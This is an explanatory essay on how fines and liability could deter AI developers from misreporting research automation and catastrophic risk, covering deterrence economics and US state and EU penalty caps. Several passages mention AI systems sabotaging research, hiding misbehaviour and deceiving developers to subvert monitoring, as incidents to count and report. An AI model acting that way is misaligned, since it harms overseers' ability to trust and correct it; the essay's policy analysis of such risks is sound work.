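# Limited liability and the penalties for misreporting AI risk

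## What developers report, and why a fine may not deter a false report

Limited liability is the rule that a company's shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. The rule lets companies raise money from strangers for risky ventures. It also means that when a company has done wrong, a court or regulator can collect no more than the company's own assets.

That cap now matters in practice for AI regulation. Developers of the most advanced AI systems increasingly use those systems to build the next ones, and governments have little way of knowing how far this has gone except by asking the developers. A regulator can audit the answers and fine a developer for a false one. But legislatures limit fines, companies can pay only what they have, and the harm a false report helps cause could exceed the company's entire value.

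### What a developer could report

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do part of the work of developing new AI systems. This work includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and analysing the results. For Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, automation includes anything from asking a model for hypotheses to handing every stage to teams of artificial researchers.

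AI systems that improve the software behind AI systems could set off a feedback loop that produces dangerous capabilities before anyone has built defences. They could also weaken oversight, because when fewer people do the research by hand, fewer understand it well enough to catch mistakes. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect could go the other way, since AI can also speed up safety research and checking, and they argue for collecting data largely because of this uncertainty. They propose 14 metrics, five of which give a fair idea of the range.

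| Metric | What the developer would report | What can blur it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute distribution | How much processing power goes to training, experiments, internal use of AI and outside customers | Customer demand and efficiency gains also move the shares |
| Capital share | Compute costs as a percentage of all research spending | Chip prices, large training runs and waste |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Staff answers on AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run or releasing a model | Answers are subjective, and staff may prefer to play AI's part down |
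| AI subversion incidents | Number and severity of cases in which AI systems tried to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour | Definitions are loose, and the systems may evade detection |
| Researcher time allocation | Hours spent writing code, directing AI systems and checking their output | Company priorities shift, and software misses thinking done away from a screen |

Chan and colleagues suggest the first four for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals. They recommend time tracking to the companies themselves. Compute figures look the most promising for a regulator because developers already track them closely to control costs.

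Even an accounting ratio leaves room for choice. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else. Its capital share is 6/8, or 75%. If it books $2 billion of that computing as service to customers, the share falls to 4/6, or 67%, even though its research hasn't changed.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

Two leading developers published figures of this kind in September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which Fortune (2026) called unusually granular, came out on September 6. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. People still steered the agents a good deal. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully had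 needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. These figures go out of date quickly. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* followed on September 17. It covers how much of the research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a human supervised and approved. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, and it was not fully autonomous in any of the work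 measured.

To calculate the 26%, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, chat messages and documents and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the automation levels. 吕 (2026) reported in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* that Anthropic conceded that the line between collaborating and leading is partly subjective and that comparisons between laboratories need common methods and outside checks. Before calling such a figure false, a regulator would have to examine the sample, the categories and the evaluator.

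Both companies published voluntarily and faced no consequences at any particular value. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out that neither had proposed thresholds at which its metrics would trigger limits. They propose instead that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, and that if nobody can explain it, any release that depends on it should wait until somebody can. Because high automation is currently good publicity and reporting it had no set consequences, the companies' openness in September is weak evidence of how developers would report once a high number could hurt them.

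### The proposal for compulsory reports

OpenAI wrote in September that the law should require companies to track their progress in public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has also proposed compulsory reporting, but the filings would be confidential. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have begun training a model with 10²⁶ or more computing operations and have spent $100 million or more on training in the past year. Each would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in its research automation. ARI modelled this on the quarterly and special filings that American listed companies make to the securities regulator.

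Developers would report auditable measures, such as the share of compute devoted to autonomous work, and use their own estimates only as a supplement. They would also report how much of the AI's output humans review. They would have to keep internal records, which the regulator could examine itself or through an accredited private verifier if a filing warranted a closer look.

ARI proposes penalties for developers that make knowingly false statements or fail to keep the records, but it names no amounts. A developer that finds and corrects its own errors in good faith would be protected, and nobody would face a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone.

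### Why a developer might understate

That last assurance covers only penalties. Under the same blueprint, examiners' findings could lead to stricter reporting duties for a developer and inform the next round of safety standards, and senior officials could temporarily halt development in an emergency. Other proposals tie consequences directly to the reported figures. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes setting thresholds for risky kinds of automated research and pushing developers that pass one to shift resources towards applications or safety. In an illustration from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), research on new capabilities takes 66% of a developer's compute without such a policy and 20% with it. A developer that expected a cut of that size would have an obvious reason to report a low number, and Chan and colleagues warn that companies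 could understate their automation for fear of government intervention.

It is harder to estimate how much a developer would gain by avoiding a limit. In one case, after OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on August 7, the chips allocated to Astra in one type of training fell by 59.2% in a week, but researchers allocated more chips to other models, which made up about 85% of the drop. A developer may therefore lose less from a narrow limit than it first appears. A limit on research automation as a whole would leave fewer other uses for the compute, so the gain from misreporting would probably be larger. That gain is what the developer expects to earn or save because the regulator believes the false report.

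Developers also have the opportunity to misreport. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined developer could defeat their basic method of logging and classifying compute. Staff could label capabilities research as something else, or the company could use compute that its logs don't cover. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with extra measures. They also note that figures can become skewed in the developer's favor without anyone deciding to lie, and that lower-level staff may conspire without the leadership knowing.

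Outside evaluators with a high level of access have already met some of these difficulties. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluation group, had found most informative. According to AP (2026), the assessment's main finding was that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. A regulator with legal powers could demand to see everything, but it would still have to interpret the evidence, and METR reported that much of what was redacted had several plausible readings.

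Experts who accept the same figure can disagree widely about what it implies. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times what it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that speeding up research labour about five times would be enough, if that is what "productivity" means here. For the purposes of a penalty, a misreport is a report the developer knows to be false or misleading. When honest estimates are this far apart, a developer can choose the most convenient one, and a regulator will struggle to prove that the developer knew it was misleading. ARI's preference for compute shares over self-estimates makes sense for this reason, although the dispute would then be about how the developer classified its compute.

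### Audit and fine

The simplest audit-and-fine scheme works like income tax. Every developer reports on itself. The regulator checks some of the reports, chosen at random or on suspicion, against logs, accounts and interviews. If the regulator proves a misreport, the developer pays a fine.

The threat depends on the detection probability, which is the audit rate multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes a false report. If the regulator audits one report in four and an audit exposes a false report 40% of the time, the detection probability is 10%.

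Auditors are more likely to catch a false report if they run more checks, but this takes more work. For their own audits, Bodkin and colleagues calculated that nine random checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of research contributions would fail, but that 45 are needed if only 5% would. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that auditors choose at random. Someone hiding automation will put it where auditors seldom look, so random checks for misreports would probably do worse.

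Two invented developers show what happens next.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Market value (what all the shares are worth to investors) | $800 billion | $4 billion |
| Payable assets (money that could in fact be collected) | $60 billion | $300 million |
| Gain from misreporting | $2 billion | $100 million |
| Detection probability | 10% | 10% |

Payable assets are far below market value because most of a young company's share price rests on profits that investors hope for later. Suppose the fine is $1.5 billion. The small developer can pay only $300 million, so a one-in-ten chance of being fined has an expected cost of $30 million. If it could pay in full, the expected cost would be $150 million, which is more than the $100 million it gains by lying. As it is, lying leaves it $70 million ahead, and this would still be true if the fine were $15 billion.

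Lawyers and economists call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full sum that a court or regulator could order. The term is a little overstated, because the company may still lose everything it has. If it is fined more than it can pay, it will probably enter bankruptcy, in which a court divides what is left among those it owes. The shareholders lose their shares, but limited liability protects their houses and savings, and the rest of the fine goes unpaid.

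The large developer can easily pay $1.5 billion. It still lies, because the expected cost of $150 million is much less than the $2 billion gain. A much bigger fine would deter it, if the law allowed one. These figures exclude lost customers, lost contracts and personal consequences for the executives, any of which might deter a company that the fine alone would not.

### The fine for the lie and the damages for the harm

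A developer that misreports risk can owe a fine, damages, or both. The fine punishes the false report itself, and the regulator can impose it as soon as it has proved its case, even if no one has been harmed. Damages compensate people for harm that has already happened, and those people must normally show that the developer's conduct caused their loss.

Suppose the hidden automation contributes to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The large developer's payable assets would cover 6% of the damages and the small developer's 0.03%, so both are judgment-proof, and both might be worth much less by the time a court ruled. But to deter a false report, a fine only has to outweigh what the developer gains by lying, allowing for the odds of getting away with it. The large developer's gain is $2 billion, or 0.2% of the harm. Fines could therefore still keep a company's reports honest even though no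 company could pay for a catastrophe.

A developer that truthfully discloses a dangerous degree of automation and carries on owes no fine for a false report. Unless the regulator acts on the disclosure, the main financial pressure left is the prospect of damages. ARI's blueprint would keep that pressure in place, because complying with it would give a developer no immunity under state law. A developer that lied could then owe both the fine and damages, and after a disaster the regulator and the victims would be claiming against the same assets.

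## How large the penalty has to be

The smallest fine that would deter misreporting depends on the gain from misreporting and the probability of detection. Jeremy Bentham had worked out much of the reasoning by the end of the eighteenth century. The version economists use now goes back to Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968. Becker treated an offence as an ordinary choice and set aside theories about criminal character. In his account, people offend when they expect to do better that way than by putting their time and money into something else. This is crude as an account of burglary, but it fairly describes a company deciding what to put in a regulatory filing.

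### The break-even fine

Call the gain from misreporting *g*, the fine *f* and the detection probability *p*. If the regulator misses the lie, which happens with probability 1 − *p*, the developer keeps *g*. If the regulator proves the lie, the developer ends up with *g* − *f*. On average, lying brings in:

(1 − *p*) × *g* + *p* × (*g* − *f*) = *g* − *p* × *f*

An honest developer gains nothing and, for the moment, pays nothing. Lying stops being worthwhile once *p* × *f* is at least *g*, so the fine has to be at least *g* ÷ *p*. At exactly that level the developer has no reason to prefer honesty over lying, so a sensible regulator would set the fine a little higher.

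Two new hypothetical developers, with far more to gain than the earlier pair, show how quickly the required fine grows. Their figures stay the same from here on. The regulator audits half of all reports, and an audit exposes half of the misreports it covers. The probability of detection is therefore 25%, so the fine has to be four times the gain.

| | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
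| Market value | $1 trillion | $5 billion |
| Payable assets | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Gain from misreporting | $20 billion | $1 billion |
| Detection probability | 25% | 25% |
| Fine needed | $80 billion | $4 billion |

The large developer has a yearly turnover of $50 billion, so the fine it needs to face is more than a year and a half of sales. It could pay, if the law allowed a fine of that size. The small developer could not. The most it can lose is $1 billion, and a one-in-four chance of losing that costs it $250 million on average, against a gain of $1 billion. Even if the regulator caught every lie, the small developer would only break even. (Payable assets here include whatever remains of the gain.)

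With $100 billion to collect from the large developer and a 25% chance of collecting it, the regulator can deter lies worth up to $25 billion, or 2.5% of the company's market value. If escaping a limit on its research would raise the developer's market value by more than that, no fine the regulator could collect would deter a false report at this rate of detection.

Since only the product of *p* and *f* matters in this calculation, a regulator could save on audits by raising the fine. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a survey of the economics that followed Becker, gives the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection. A $10,000 fine with a 10% chance deters just as well and costs much less to enforce. In the large developer's case, the regulator's saving would be modest. Raising the fine from $80 billion to the full $100 billion would allow detection to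 fall from 25% to 20%, so the regulator could audit 40% of reports instead of half.

Even that saving might not materialise, because judges and juries may become reluctant to convict when the punishment is very severe, as Becker noted. A court might well hesitate to take every available dollar from a leading AI company. If the larger fine made courts so cautious that the detection probability fell to 19%, the expected fine would be $19 billion and lying would be profitable again.

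The product rule also assumes that the developer is risk-neutral. Becker showed that someone who dislikes risk responds more to a larger fine, and someone who likes risk responds more to a higher chance of conviction. A company whose shareholders own many other stocks is probably close to neutral, but limited liability pushes a company with few assets to act more like someone who likes risk. Raising the fine above $1 billion makes no difference to the small developer, while each extra percentage point of detection probability still adds $10 million to its expected penalty.

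The 25% chance used so far applies to a single report. Under the quarterly filing that ARI proposes, a developer hiding its automation for a year would have to lie four times. Stigler's *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974) gives the chance of at least one conviction in *n* offences as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For four reports that is 68%, so a fine of about $29 billion would outweigh a gain of $20 billion for the year.

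The formula assumes that audits are independent, which overstates the chance of detection. If one audit misses a lie because the logs don't show it, the next will probably miss it too. Suppose that half of all lies are invisible to auditors and that any audit can expose the other half. The chance of detection over four quarters is then only 47%, and the fine has to be about $43 billion. Frequent reports still help, but they help more if the auditors change their methods. The examples below assume a single report.

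### When honest developers pay fines too

Auditors will sometimes call an honest report false. A developer may have a good reason for booking $2 billion of computing to customers instead of research, and an examiner may disagree. If *q* is the chance that the regulator fines an honest developer, honesty costs *q* × *f* on average. Lying still brings in *g* − *p* × *f*. Lying is now unprofitable only if:

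(*p* − *q*) × *f* ≥ *g*

A fine deters misreporting only if a developer is more likely to be fined for a false report than for an accurate one. A developer that expects to pay the fine whatever it writes has no reason to give up the gain from misreporting. Stigler had already observed that convicting innocent people encourages crime for this reason. Polinsky and Shavell credit Png with showing in 1986 that missing the guilty and punishing the innocent both weaken deterrence.

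Suppose one in ten audits of honest developers ends in a wrongful fine. With half of reports audited, *q* is 5%. The gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 20, so the required fine rises by a quarter, to $100 billion for the large developer and $5 billion for the small one. The large developer's payable assets now just cover the fine. The small developer would owe its entire market value, five times what anyone could collect from it.

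A fine of $100 billion would also cost an honest large developer an average of $5 billion per report, because one report in twenty would be penalized by mistake and the developer would lose everything it could pay. Polinsky and Shavell write that people facing such a risk are likely to spend too much on precautions against a mistaken finding, and that some will give up the activity even though it is worth doing. An AI developer might pay lawyers to defend every classification, or report more automation than it really has. Overstated figures are less dangerous than understated ones, but they would still lead a regulator to misjudge which companies need attention. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine may be substantially lower where honest parties greatly outnumber offenders and dislike risk.

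A higher standard of proof protects honest developers but lets more liars go. It helps deterrence only if the rate of wrongful fines falls by more percentage points than the rate of deserved ones. If stricter proof cut wrongful fines from 5% to 1% and deserved ones from 25% to 22%, the gap would widen to 21 points and the fine needed would drop to about $95 billion. If deserved fines fell to 18% instead, the gap would be 17 points and the fine needed would be about $118 billion, more than the large developer could pay.

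Requiring proof that the developer knew its report was false involves the same trade-off. Clear definitions are more promising because they can reduce both kinds of error. If the rules define in advance how to count computing that serves both customers and research, an honest developer is less likely to get it wrong, and a dishonest one will find it harder to pass off a false report as a mistake.

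### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

Economists more often base the fine on the harm than on the gain. In Polinsky and Shavell's survey, the standard fine is the harm divided by the probability of detection. An act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of detection should carry a fine of $4,000. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose. A gain-based fine, by contrast, is meant to stop the act altogether.

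When harm is only a possibility, the calculation uses the expected harm. Suppose the large developer's lie adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, and dividing by 25% gives a fine of $40 billion, which the large developer could comfortably pay.

The developer would also lie, because the expected fine is $10 billion and the gain is $20 billion. Economists usually count the developer's profit as a benefit to society, so they would call this the right outcome because the lie produces more than it destroys. Stigler objected to counting an offender's gains this way, and asked what evidence there was that society valued the satisfaction an offender got from murder or arson.

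Unlike arson, AI research can be useful, and some of the $20 billion may come from products that people want. Some may also be business taken from rivals that obeyed the limits. A false report from one large developer also makes comparisons across the industry unreliable, which matters a good deal to a regulator but isn't counted in the expected-harm figure. If the purpose of the scheme is to obtain truthful reports, a $40 billion fine is too small, and it has to be $80 billion.

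For the small developer, the harm-based fine is instead the larger of the two. If the developer's lie adds the same risk, that fine is again $40 billion, while the gain-based fine is $4 billion. The company can pay only $1 billion, so it could not pay either fine in full.

There is still a serious argument for basing the penalty on harm. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell 1993) compares harm-based and gain-based penalties, assuming that courts make mistakes. Suppose someone gains $1,000 from an act and the court estimates the gain at $950. A penalty equal to the estimated gain leaves the offender $50 ahead, so the offender will act whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. With a harm-based penalty, the court could underestimate a $200,000 harm by half and still deter the act.

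They also calculated the effect for a million people whose gains and harms ranged independently from $1 to $100. With perfect information, the total benefit to society was $16.665 million. When the court could be wrong by up to $1 about both gain and harm, that benefit fell by 32% under gain-based penalties and by less than 1% under harm-based ones. With errors of up to $25 about harm and still only $1 about gain, the losses were 35% and 4%, respectively. The loss under gain-based penalties comes from people whose gains the court slightly underestimates, because all of them go ahead.

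The same thing can happen to an AI regulator. If it estimates the large developer's gain from lying at $19 billion when the actual gain is $20 billion, it will set the fine at $76 billion. The expected cost of lying is then $19 billion, so the developer lies because it still expects to come out $1 billion ahead.

But the case for basing penalties on harm depends on how well anyone can estimate it. Polinsky and Shavell proved that harm-based penalties do better than gain-based ones when errors about harm are small enough and the people involved can predict them. Errors about AI disasters are not small. Informed people could believe that the lie adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk, which makes the expected harm $1 billion and the fine $4 billion, or that it adds a full percentage point, which makes the fine $400 billion. The gain is also uncertain, as the redeployment of OpenAI's chips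 after the Astra restriction showed, but budgets, board papers and the share price provide some evidence of it.

A better option for this case, also from the 1993 paper, is to charge the estimated gain plus a margin large enough to cover most underestimates. The paper's reason is that smaller penalties cost less to litigate. For the large developer, a fine of $100 billion would deter even if the true gain were $25 billion, so the regulator could underestimate the gain by a fifth and still deter. A 5% rate of wrongful fines would use up that margin. Where the expected harm is clearly greater than the gain, a harm-based fine would be higher and would also deter, so the regulator should charge whichever is larger, up to what it can collect.

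### Penalties before and after the harm

Damages are also based on harm, but they are paid only after the disaster. If the $10 trillion disaster happened and a court held the large developer responsible, the developer would pay $100 billion, leaving 99% of the damages unpaid. The lie raises the chance of that outcome by only one in a thousand, so its expected cost is $100 million for the large developer and $1 million for the small one.

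| Average cost of lying to the developer | Large developer | Small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-based fine ($80 billion or $4 billion) | $20 billion | $250 million |
| Harm-based fine ($40 billion for either) | $10 billion | $250 million |
| Damages after the disaster ($10 trillion for either) | $100 million | $1 million |

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, observes that someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. As a result, companies take up dangerous activities that they would avoid if they had to bear the full losses, and they take too little care in carrying them out. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

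In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, and more care makes an accident less likely. The best level of care for society minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability, a company must pay for every accident it causes, but it cannot lose more than its assets. If the harm would exceed its assets, the company counts only those assets as its loss. Its spending on care then rises with its assets, and if the assets are low enough it spends nothing.

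Negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take proper care, gives a stronger incentive than strict liability. Suppose a safety measure costs the large developer $80 million and would halve the added risk, from 0.1% to 0.05%, reducing expected harm to society by $5 billion. Under strict liability, the measure would save the developer only $50 million of its $100 million in expected damages, so the developer would not buy it. Under negligence, if courts accept the measure as proper care, it would save the developer the full $100 million, so the developer would buy it. If the measure cost $200 million, the developer would refuse it under either rule, even though it would still reduce expected harm by $5 billion.

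A fine for a false report is also all-or-nothing. Unless it is wrongly fined, a developer that tells the truth avoids the whole penalty and so gets the full benefit of complying.

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) compares damages with safety rules that apply in advance. In its model, damages also deter less because victims may never sue. The harm may be spread across too many people, or nobody may be able to trace it to its source. If victims of the AI disaster had only a 50% chance of bringing a successful case, the large developer's expected cost would fall from $100 million to $50 million.

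Safety rules avoid both problems, since a company must comply before it operates. Their weakness in the model is that the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might do, so it sets one standard for all of them. Companies that pose little danger then take more precautions than they should, and the most dangerous take too few. Using rules and damages together is usually best, because the threat of damages leads the more dangerous companies to go beyond the standard. But if companies can pay only a small part of the harm, that threat doesn't lead them to do more than the rules require.

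AI developers that could pay for only 1% or 0.01% of the damage from a disaster are probably in that position. The main problem is then that the regulator doesn't know how much risk each developer poses. Truthful reports would help the regulator to require more of the developers that pose more risk. False reports undermine these requirements, which are the only instrument that doesn't depend on the developer's wealth.

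*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell 2003) gives an example in which an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10% chance of causing a harm of 1,000. Damages deter only people with assets of at least 500, since a 10% chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. A penalty that is certain to be imposed for the act itself deters anyone with assets of at least 50.

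A fine's advantage over damages is smaller when detection is imperfect. If the authorities discovered the act a quarter of the time, the person would need assets of 200 for a fine to deter them. If they discovered it a tenth of the time, the person would need 500 and the advantage would be gone. The advantage depends on how much more likely the authorities are to prove the act than the act is to cause harm. For the large developer those chances are 25% and 0.1%, a ratio of 250. A fine would deter its lie if it had $80 billion in payable assets, but damages alone would require $20 trillion. That is twice the cost of the disaster, so damages would fail even if the company could pay every victim in full.

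This advantage depends entirely on finding the lie before the disaster. If a developer hides its automation so well that only an investigation after a catastrophe would uncover it, the chance of proving the lie is at most 0.1%. The fine would then have to be at least $20 trillion, and it would add nothing in practice because the damages would already have exhausted the company's assets. With $100 billion in payable assets and $20 billion to gain from lying, the large developer tells the truth only if the probability of detection is at least 20%. If that probability were 2%, the fine would have to equal the company's market value.

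That threshold is a concern because the most dangerous lies may also be the hardest to detect. A developer that moves some computing from one budget line to another leaves records, but if it doesn't tell its regulator about sabotage by its own AI systems, few employees may know about the sabotage and the systems themselves may help to hide it. An average detection probability of 25% could mean 45% for the first kind of lie and 5% for the second.

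Shavell gives a further reason for keeping damages even when they deter weakly. If a regulator knows little about how dangerous an act is, a penalty imposed after the harm can rest on evidence that an earlier one would have lacked. A regulator can fine a developer only for false answers to questions it thought to ask. But Shavell also concludes that society does better to prevent the act directly when sanctions are ineffective because offenders are hard to catch or have little to lose. This applies to the small developer, which has little to lose.

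### When a larger lie costs no more

Once a developer has decided to lie, penalties discourage a larger lie only if they rise with its size. Economists call this effect marginal deterrence. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing five dollars and so might as well steal five thousand.

Limited assets create the same problem even when the law is not harsh. At a 25% detection probability, the fine has to be four times the gain, so the small developer reaches the limit of its payable assets at a gain of $250 million and the large developer at $25 billion. Beyond that limit, a developer pays the same fine however much it gains from the lie.

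Suppose the small developer can gain $900 million by understating how much of its research is done by AI agents. It could gain another $100 million by also concealing that nobody reviews the agents' work, which is far more dangerous. If the fine is $1 billion or more whether it tells one lie or both, its expected cost is $250 million in either case. The developer comes out $650 million ahead if it tells only the first lie and $750 million ahead if it tells both, so it tells both.

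The regulator could change the developer's choice by reducing the fine for the lesser lie to $500 million. The expected cost of that lie falls to $125 million, the developer comes out $775 million ahead, and it no longer wants to hide the missing reviews. But a lighter fine may tempt developers that would otherwise have been honest, a conflict that Polinsky and Shavell identify in their survey. The large developer would also gain $900 million from the lesser lie. It could easily pay the $3.6 billion fine needed to keep it truthful, but a $500 million fine would make the lie profitable, so no single fine for that lie suits both companies.

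The regulator can avoid that conflict by making the combined lie, the worse of the two, more likely to be detected. If it raised the chance of exposing the missing reviews so that the combined lie had a 40% detection probability, that lie's expected cost to the small developer would be $400 million. The developer would then keep $600 million from the combined lie and $650 million from the lesser one, so it would still lie, but less dangerously. This only works if auditors can look for the worse lie separately. When the same inspection covers everything in a report, they may have little control over which lies it exposes.

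The flat part of the schedule also affects later reports. A small developer that filed a serious lie in March could already be fined everything it can pay. Repeating the lie in June gives the auditors another chance to find it but adds nothing to the possible fine. Reporting an honest figure instead would lead them to ask what had changed since March.

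## What the law allows a regulator to fine

No AI law allows a fine close to the $80 billion that would keep the large developer honest. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws against false statements about catastrophic AI risk, but none of them can collect more than $3 million per violation. The European Union can fine a developer a percentage of its turnover, which comes to $1.5 billion for the large developer. Older, more general laws allow larger sums, but they fit a false report to an AI regulator less well.

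### The three state laws

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York and Illinois followed with laws that share most of its wording. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) bars developers of frontier models (those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations) from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and may not mislead anyone about whether they follow it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

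A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim can still bring a fine. This makes a regulator's case easier to win than under ARI's proposal, which would punish only knowingly false statements.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in its amended form on January 1, 2027, has the same ban and exemption. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets the same maximum penalties and also leaves enforcement to the state's Attorney General.

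Illinois also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must see unredacted documents, can have no financial interest in the developer, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The auditor has to check compliance with the section of the law that bans false statements, so the audits should make false statements more likely to be detected. But even if the audits exposed every lie, a $3 million fine would deter only lies that gain the developer less than $3 million.

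All three laws ban every frontier developer from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they provide fines only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If the small developer has revenue of $200 million a year, it would break the law by lying about catastrophic risk but face no fine under these statutes. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that such companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state might then need further laws.

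### Whether a false automation figure counts

None of the state laws mentions research automation. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

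Suppose a large developer announces that AI does 30% of its research when the real figure is 60%. That statement appears to be about productivity, so the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that it was also about catastrophic risk. The Attorney General might argue that people who do less of the research are less able to oversee it, but the court could easily disagree.

A false claim about human review would be a stronger case. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Their frameworks must also cover the risk that a model gets around oversight. A developer that said in its summary that staff check all its agents' work, when nobody does, would be misdescribing how it manages that risk. A developer that never assessed its research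 agents would have less to summarise, but it might be breaking its own framework, which carries the same maximum fine.

Hiding sabotage by an AI system could also be a violation. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to subvert monitoring. Such deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk, so developers would probably not have to report many of the subversion incidents that Chan and colleagues want them to count.

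New York could close part of the gap without a new statute, because the office that will run its scheme can consider additional reporting requirements when it makes rules. If the office required automation figures, a developer would find it much harder to argue that the law doesn't cover them, but the maximum fine would stay the same.

### The European fine

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose AI models directly. *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information in reply to a formal request. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, so although there is no separate good-faith defence, a provider that took proper care over an answer that turned out to be wrong should escape a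 fine. Article 101 doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so it is unclear whether two misleading answers could bring two full fines.

A developer could be punished for lying about research automation only if the Commission had asked about it, and the Commission's power to ask covers information it needs to check compliance with the Act. A developer might argue that the Act does not apply to its research agents, because the definition of a general-purpose AI model in SpringLex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market.

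The scope of that exclusion is open to argument. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Purely internal uses can be exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A leading developer's research agents probably run on such models. The Commission therefore has a reasonable case that the Act covers agents in regular use, and a weaker one that it covers an experimental model still in development.

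### What the caps can deter

At a 25% detection probability, a fine deters gains of up to a quarter of its size.

| | California | New York and Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | Attorney General, through the courts | Attorney General, through the courts | European Commission |
| Unit for counting | Each violation, without a definition | Each violation, without a definition | No unit in Article 101 |
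| What excuses a false statement | Good faith and reasonableness | Good faith and reasonableness | Absence of intent and negligence |
| Highest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Largest gain deterred | $250,000 | $250,000, then $750,000 | $375 million on a turnover of $50 billion |

The large developer stands to gain $20 billion, which is 80,000 times the largest gain that California's cap on fines can deter and 53 times the largest that the European cap can. The European cap would have to be 160% of turnover to allow a fine of $80 billion.

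The state fines also look small beside the harm these laws address. One million dollars is 0.1% of the $1 billion in property damage at which a risk counts as catastrophic under SB 53. Under the harm-based rule, a $1 million fine with a 25% chance of detection is large enough only if the lie adds no more than $250,000 of expected harm. A lie reaches that limit if it raises the probability of a $1 billion disaster by one in 4,000, or of the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier example by one in 40 million.

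Under present law, the statutory cap limits the fine well before bankruptcy does for both developers. The large developer could pay the European maximum more than 60 times over from its $100 billion in payable assets. Three percent of the small developer's $200 million turnover is only $6 million, so the higher limit of €15 million applies, which is a tiny part of the $1 billion it could pay. Insolvency would become the main obstacle only if legislators raised the caps a great deal.

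### Counting more violations

A prosecutor could instead try to multiply the fine by counting several violations. If each false quarterly summary is one violation, the fines for a year of false summaries would total up to $4 million in California and $10 million in New York. If each day counts as a violation, California's maximum rises to $365 million a year, enough to deter a gain of about $91 million.

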